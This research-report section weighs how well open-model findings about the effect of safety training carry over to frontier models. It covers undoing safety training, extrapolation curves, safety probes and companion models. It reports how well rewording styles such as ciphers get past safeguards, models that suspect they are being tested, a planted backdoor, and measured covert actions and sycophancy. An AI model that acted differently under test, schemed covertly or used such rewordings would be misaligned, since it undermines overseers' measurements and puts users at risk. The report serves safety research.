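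### Why undoing safety training is a poor substitute

Instead of training a pair, an outsider could use a released assistant whose safety training someone has undone. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, found that the gap in dangerous capabilities between safety-trained models and versions without their safeguards often widens as models get larger.

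A gap in unsafe rates between two such versions equals D only if the altered model behaves like one that never had safety training:

U(undone) − U(final) = D + [U(undone) − U(without)]

The last bracket is the error. Suppose the true rates are 60% without safety training and 4% with it, so D is 56 points. If some refusals remain and the altered model's rate is only 45%, the estimate is 41 points. If the model has instead learned to comply with almost any request and its rate is 85%, the estimate is 81 points.

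Refusals can survive an attempt to remove them, as they did in some of the existing helpful-only models. In Plaut's experiments, a Llama agent that had safety training and then helpfulness training scored 2.39 for safety, compared with 1.495 for one that had only helpfulness training. Plaut wasn't trying to undo the safety training, and a deliberate attempt would probably remove more of its effect. But a low refusal rate wouldn't prove that the model was now the same as it would have been without safety training. The web and safety versions of OLMo 2 had almost the same refusal rate after SFT, yet the same further training affected them differently.

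Undoing safety training can also damage other abilities. Suppose an assistant that never had safety training would attempt 80% of harmful requests and give real help in 75% of those attempts, for an unsafe rate of 60%. A model whose safety training had been undone might attempt 95% of the requests but give real help in only half of those attempts, for an unsafe rate of 47.5%. Its low refusal rate would make the removal look successful, but using its unsafe rate as the baseline would understate the effect of safety training.

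Testing the model on harmless tasks before and after the alteration can reveal such damage, but it doesn't give the missing 60%. The model may lose more ability in some subjects than in others, and the original assistant is hard to test directly on dangerous subjects because of its refusals.

Comparing generations this way can also mislead, because safety training may be harder to undo in one generation than in another. Suppose D is 56 points and the final unsafe rate is 4% in both generations, but the altered models have unsafe rates of 55% and 35% because the newer one keeps more of its refusals. The estimates would then be 51 and 31 points, and the contribution of safety training would seem to have fallen by 20 points even though D had not changed.

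A team with its own matched pair can measure the error by undoing the safety arm's training and comparing the result with the helpful arm, which shows how the model would have behaved without the safety examples. If the altered model gave harmful help 10 points less often than the helpful arm, the method would underestimate D by 10 points for that pair. The error could be quite different for a commercial assistant with far more safety training.

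## Judging whether open-model findings hold for frontier models

Suppose safety training lowers the unsafe rate of an 8-billion-parameter open model from 40% to 10%. Someone could use this result to claim that safety training also changes a frontier model's unsafe rate, that it lowers the rate, or that it lowers the rate by about 30 points. These claims concern the existence, direction and size of an effect, and each needs more evidence than the one before.

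Latif and colleagues ran one test on both small open models and commercial ones, so their results can be used to check all three claims. They reworded the SORRY-Bench requests in 20 styles, such as slang, an appeal to logic, a cipher or another language. They used the benchmark's own judge to measure how often each model fulfilled the requests.

| Model | Original requests | Average over 20 styles | Most effective style |
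|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0% | 13.4% | 26.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2% | 19.7% | 57.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2% | 21.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.1% | 32.8% | 91.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.2% | 38.0% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.6% | 44.4% | 94.4% |

Every model had at least one style that made it more likely to comply, so the weakness also exists in frontier models. Chance tends to inflate the highest of 20 scores, but with 440 requests per style it would add only three or four points to GPT-5.5's compliance rate, and the measured increase was nine points.

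Rewording raised the average rate of the three small models by about 10 to 20 points but lowered it slightly for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. These averages are hard to interpret, because a model that can't work in a cipher scores as though it had refused. The most effective style added over 60 points for each small model, compared with between 9 and 40 for the commercial ones.

Safeguards outside the model may explain some of this. In the audit's main test, about 21% of the SORRY-Bench requests to GPT-5.5 were blocked by a provider or got an empty response, and the audit scored those as safe.

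### Scale, training and use

Frontier models are probably much larger than most open models, but frontier developers seldom publish the sizes. Ettinger and colleagues report a safety score for two sizes of Olmo 3 Think, and a higher score means a safer model.

| Size | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | After longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 | none |
| 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

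Predicting the same score changes at 32B as at 7B gives the right direction for both DPO and RL. The predicted change is close for RL (3.0 points against a measured 3.5) but nearly four times too large for DPO (1.9 against 0.5). This is also an easy test, since the 32B model is less than five times the size of the 7B model.

The amount of RL made a bigger difference than the model's size. For Olmo 3.1, the team extended the 32B run from 750 to 2,300 steps on the same data, which has no safety category, and the score rose by another 14.8 points. If the gain had continued at the rate of the first 750 steps, the final score would have been

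65.3 + 3.5 × (2,300 / 750) ≈ 76.0

and not 83.6. A frontier developer may do far more RL than this, on different tasks, so a short open run is a poor guide to the size of its effect.

Even the direction of an effect can depend on the test. The developers' score rises during DPO at both sizes, but the audit of the 7B checkpoints found more unsafe answers after DPO. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports a much larger change for the worse, with Olmo 3 7B's compliance on one group of harmful role-play prompts rising from 39.3% to 70.0% during DPO. Its method looks for behaviours that DPO has changed, so a rise this large is probably not typical. The paper also describes harmful compliance in OLMo 2 32B, which suggests the problem isn't confined to very small models.

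Frontier developers rarely disclose their data mixes, and the effect of safety examples can depend on the rest of the mix. The Olmo team added up to 100,000 safety examples to a set of 100,000 maths, science and code examples. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, rose from 19.0 to 33.0, presumably because the safety answers were the only ordinary conversation in the data. Frontier models learn to chat from many other examples. If two small models are trained without those examples and differ only in safety data, the one with safety data could also be the better assistant, which would make it harder to isolate the effect of safety training.

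Neuwinger and colleagues found that short task requests in their safety data were almost always paired with refusals, so they added harmless short requests. Without that correction, a model might learn to refuse short requests in general, and a researcher could then mistake a flaw in one dataset for a general side effect of safety training.

Many frontier models also work as agents, taking dozens or hundreds of actions in a task. Suppose that each action has a chance u of being harmful, that actions are independent, and that one harmful action makes the whole task unsafe. The unsafe rate for a task with k actions is then

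U = 1 − (1 − u)^k

If safety training lowers u from 10% to 1%, its measured contribution depends heavily on the length of the task:

| Actions | Unsafe without safety training | Unsafe with it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 1.0% | 9 points |
| 50 | 99.5% | 39.5% | 60 points |
| 500 | 100.0% | 99.3% | less than 1 point |

Real actions aren't independent, since an agent that avoids one mistake may avoid similar ones later. But the example shows why a contribution measured on single chat replies doesn't carry over directly to agents, even if safety training has the same effect on each action.

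All three claims can be undermined if a model recognises tests. GPT-6 Astra, for example, often suspected that it was being tested. A frontier model like this could show the same measured improvement as a small open model that rarely suspects a test, even though the frontier model's everyday behaviour hardly changed.

### Answers written by models that already refuse

A matched pair trained with an open recipe needs a helpful-only model that has learned no refusals, but other assistants generated most of the available training data. According to Ettinger and colleagues' counts for Olmo 3 Think 7B, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, generated about 78% of the 2.27 million SFT answers, and DeepSeek R1 generated another 12%. Most of the rest came from two existing maths and code datasets.

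R1's answers serve as the safety examples, so it evidently refuses some requests. Ettinger and colleagues don't describe QwQ's safety training, but nearly all of QwQ's answers are about maths, science, code or precise instructions, where refusals should be rare. Refusals are more likely among the roughly 188,000 chat and multilingual answers from R1. If 1% of those were refusals, the "general" data would contain about 1,900 refusals.

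An and colleagues got base models to refuse harmful requests by training them on only a few hundred refusals, but those refusals made up a much larger share of the training data than 1,900 in 2.27 million. We don't know whether 1,900 refusals among 2.27 million examples would have the same effect. If they did, D would be too small.

The base model has the same problem. Written-out reasoning makes up about 8% of Olmo 3's mid-training tokens, and some of it came from Gemini, QwQ and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini.

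Researchers can filter out some of the refusals. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) removed answers with phrases such as "As an AI language model" from the training mix of Tülu 2, an older open recipe that used GPT-4's answers. Neuwinger and colleagues filtered Olmo 3's instruction data to remove every reply that opened with a refusal, along with all examples from WildGuardMix. Such filters can miss a reply that changes the subject or gives a vague warning, and they can't remove what the model learned in mid-training.

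Frontier developers may have the same problem if their older assistants write training data for new ones. Refusals would then pass from one generation to the next through data that nobody labels as safety data. Developers don't publish how often this happens, so we can't tell whether D is more or less distorted in an open pair than in a frontier pair.

### Extrapolating the effect of thinking in Qwen3

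Qwen3 allows an unusually clean test of extrapolation because its written-out reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Latif and colleagues ran four sizes of the model in both modes on the 1,636 prompts in their audit. The intervals are for prompts that the model answered in both modes. The last column uses only the SORRY-Bench prompts and that benchmark's own judge.

| Size | Unsafe, off | Unsafe, on | Increase | 95% interval | Increase, SORRY-Bench's judge |
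|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | 5.7 points | 3.9 to 8.4 | 14.0 points |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | 9.1 | 7.1 to 11.4 | 22.2 |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.9 | 21.9 |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | 1.7 | 0.1 to 3.4 | 21.5 |

Thinking raised the unsafe rate at every size with both judges, but the 8B result in the main test is weak. Its interval barely excludes zero, and an exact test gives a p-value of 0.0535, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The evidence is much clearer when harmful help in the visible reasoning also counts, with an increase of 5.2 points at 8B.

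The size of the increase rises from the 0.6B model to the 1.7B model and then falls. Rounding may account for part of the fall, because the 4B and 8B models ran with their weights rounded to 4 bits, while the smaller two ran at higher precision. Each model used the same precision in both modes, so the comparison at each size is fair.

To see how well extrapolation works here, fit the simple curve

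increase = A × N^b

to the three smaller models, where N is the number of weights, and use it to predict the 8B result. The prediction for the main judge is 2.6 points, compared with a measured 1.7. For SORRY-Bench's judge it is 28.0 points, compared with 21.5. Simply assuming that 8B would show the same increase as 4B gives 2.5 and 21.9 points, which is closer in both cases.

The choice of judge matters much more when the curve is extended to frontier sizes. Fitted to all four sizes and extrapolated to a hypothetical Qwen3 with a trillion weights, the curve predicts that thinking would cause an increase of 0.1 points with the main judge, which would make it look harmless, and 51 points with SORRY-Bench's judge, which would make it look very harmful.

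The direction of the effect may also differ in frontier models. Some frontier developers train their models to reason about written safety rules before they answer, and Latif and colleagues cite evidence that this improves safety. In such a model, turning thinking on could lower the unsafe rate.

### Internal signals that improve with size

Some safety measurements follow a trend with model size. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes (small classifiers that read a model's activations) on 20 base models from five families. The probes had to distinguish between paired, nearly identical examples, such as a request about printing passable twenty-pound notes and the same request about stage money.

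The error E is the chance that a probe ranks a random pair of examples, one from each class, the wrong way round. With a million labelled examples, it falls as the number of weights N grows:

E(N) = A × N^−α

On a task of telling true statements from false ones, the error fell from 0.18 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5B) to 0.056 for the largest (72B). Wu and Wei then fitted the curve to the smaller models in each of three families and predicted the error of the next size up, on six tasks including sycophancy and jailbreaks. The predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases, compared with 54% for a straight line through the two largest models in the fit.

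This is much better than the Qwen3 extrapolation, but it extrapolates only to the next size up, for example from 14B to 32B. The slope also differs by family. Each doubling in size multiplies the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5, 0.89 in Olmo 3 and 0.93 in Ministral-3. After ten doublings, the error would be 6% of its original value with Qwen3.5's slope and 48% with Ministral-3's. An outsider wouldn't know which slope to use for Claude or GPT. Olmo 3's slope also comes from only two sizes, which is too few to check whether the trend is linear.

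A clearer internal signal doesn't make a model behave more safely. Wu and Wei probed only base models, many of which would readily continue a request that the probe had identified as harmful. Every example in their jailbreak data ended with the same refusal, so the probe had to judge the request rather than the reply. Their sycophancy probes became more accurate in larger models, even though earlier studies they cite found that sycophancy increased with model size.

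A model can also encode information about harm without acting on it, as the "uncensored" DarkIdol did. Probe error is therefore useful for planning monitors but can't substitute for D.

### Small companion models

Outsiders would have to guess less if frontier developers released small models made in a similar way to their frontier models. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring this by law. Within one to three months of deploying a frontier model, a developer would have to release an open "analog" with 0.5% to 5% as many weights, or 5 to 50 billion for a model with a trillion.

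The analog would use the frontier model's training data and a closely matching architecture. In post-training, it would learn from the frontier model's outputs, a process called distillation. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an 8B analog would cost $92,759, or about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. Doubling this to cover staff would bring it to about 0.2%.

Their main evidence concerns steering vectors, sets of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In one study they cite, researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights and found a vector that suppressed it. When the researchers translated the vector for a 1.5B Qwen and a 3B Llama, it cut the trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to below 5%, within two percentage points of the results from vectors made for those models.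 In another study, vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 or 3 billion weights worked in the 8B version.

This is encouraging evidence that techniques can transfer between models, and the backdoor study suggests that the size of an effect sometimes does as well. But the largest model in these examples has 8 billion weights, about the size of the proposed analogs. Upadhyay and colleagues say that several tools developed on Llama later transferred to proprietary frontier models, but they give no measurements. The lead author of the backdoor study is also one of the proposal's four authors, so independent replication would be valuable.

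They acknowledge that an analog might reveal trade secrets, help attackers develop jailbreaks, take customers from the main product or create more regulatory work. They would limit these risks with the cap on size, the delay before release and a security evaluation. They also concede that some behaviours may appear only in frontier models. They propose continued testing to address this, which is reasonable but leaves the main assumption unproven.

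The design has two further problems for measuring safety training. The analog learns to imitate the frontier model's behaviour through distillation and doesn't go through the same RL, so it can't show what that RL did. Measuring safety training also requires a matched pair, so the developer would have to distil a second analog from a helpful-only version of the frontier model.

Both analogs could share the same pretraining, which is the expensive part. By Upadhyay and colleagues' figures, repeating the distillation and fine-tuning would cost another $20,893, for a total of about $113,700. The second analog would help with harmful requests, so vetted API access might be wiser than publishing its weights. The pair could be used to measure D for a small model that imitates the frontier one. The developer would have to measure D for both the small model and the frontier model at least once to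 find out how close the two values are.

### A procedure for testing a finding

An outside team can test how far a finding extends before applying it to a model that it can't examine:

1. Write down whether the claim is about existence, direction or size. Fix the prompts, judge, settings and acceptable error before testing the largest model.
2. Measure the effect in at least three smaller models from one family, with the same recipe and precision. Repeat the training where possible, to find out how much the effect varies by chance.
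3. Fit a curve, predict the effect in a larger model that played no part in the fit, and then measure it. Compare the error with that of assuming no change from the next smaller model.
4. Repeat the test with another judge and another family. If the direction changes, drop the claim about direction.
5. Compare the prediction with a developer's published pair, if one measures the same thing.

OLMo 2 is a good candidate for the second and third steps. Its developers released checkpoints from each post-training stage at 1B, 7B, 13B and 32B, so a team could fit the effect of DPO on the three smaller models and predict it for the largest. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the family, lists separate SFT and DPO datasets for the 7B, 13B and 32B models. The team would have to check how much these datasets differ, because a change in data could be mistaken for an effect of size. To predict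 D, the team would have to train its own matched pair at each size.

The last step is the hardest because developers have published so few pairs. In the anti-scheming study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, covert actions fell by 8.4 percentage points in o4-mini and 12.6 in o3. A prediction for o3 based on o4-mini would have been a third too low in points but right about the relative reduction. A comparison of two models from one developer is weak evidence, but a team working with open models could reasonably test whether the absolute or the relative reduction carries over better.

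### How safely each finding generalizes

The grades below are judgements about whether each finding holds for current frontier models. "High" means that the claim is a reasonable working assumption, "medium" that it needs checking, and "low" that nobody should rely on it without evidence from the frontier model itself.

| Finding in open models | Existence | Direction | Size | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
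| Some rewordings get past safety training | High | High | Low | True of every small and commercial model in the audit, but the increases ranged from 7 to 79 points |
| The choice of judge changes the unsafe rate | High | Medium | Low | GPT-5.5 scored 3.4% with one judge and 17.0% with another |
| SFT that includes refusals lowers the unsafe rate | High | High | Low | Several families agree, but the amount depends on the base model, the other data and the judge |
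| Safety data in mid-training makes post-training seem to contribute less | High | High | Low | It follows from the subtraction, but frontier data mixes are secret |
| Probes read harm more accurately in larger models | High | High | Low | Five families agree, but their slopes differ; this isn't a measure of behaviour |
| Safety gains survive later helpfulness training | Medium | Medium | Low | The evidence comes from four models of 7B to 14B, and the later training may have been weak |
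| Thinking raises the unsafe rate | Medium | Low | Low | Training to reason about safety rules could reverse it |
| DPO undoes part of the gain from SFT | Medium | Low | Low | Most of the evidence comes from OLMo models, and the developers' own score moves the other way |
| RL without safety data makes a model safer | Medium | Low | Low | Olmo 3 Think became safer, but OLMo 2 1B lost refusals during RL on arithmetic |
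| Safety text late in pretraining protects refusals | Low | Low | Low | The benefit shrank from 9.1 points to about half a point in models with more pretraining |
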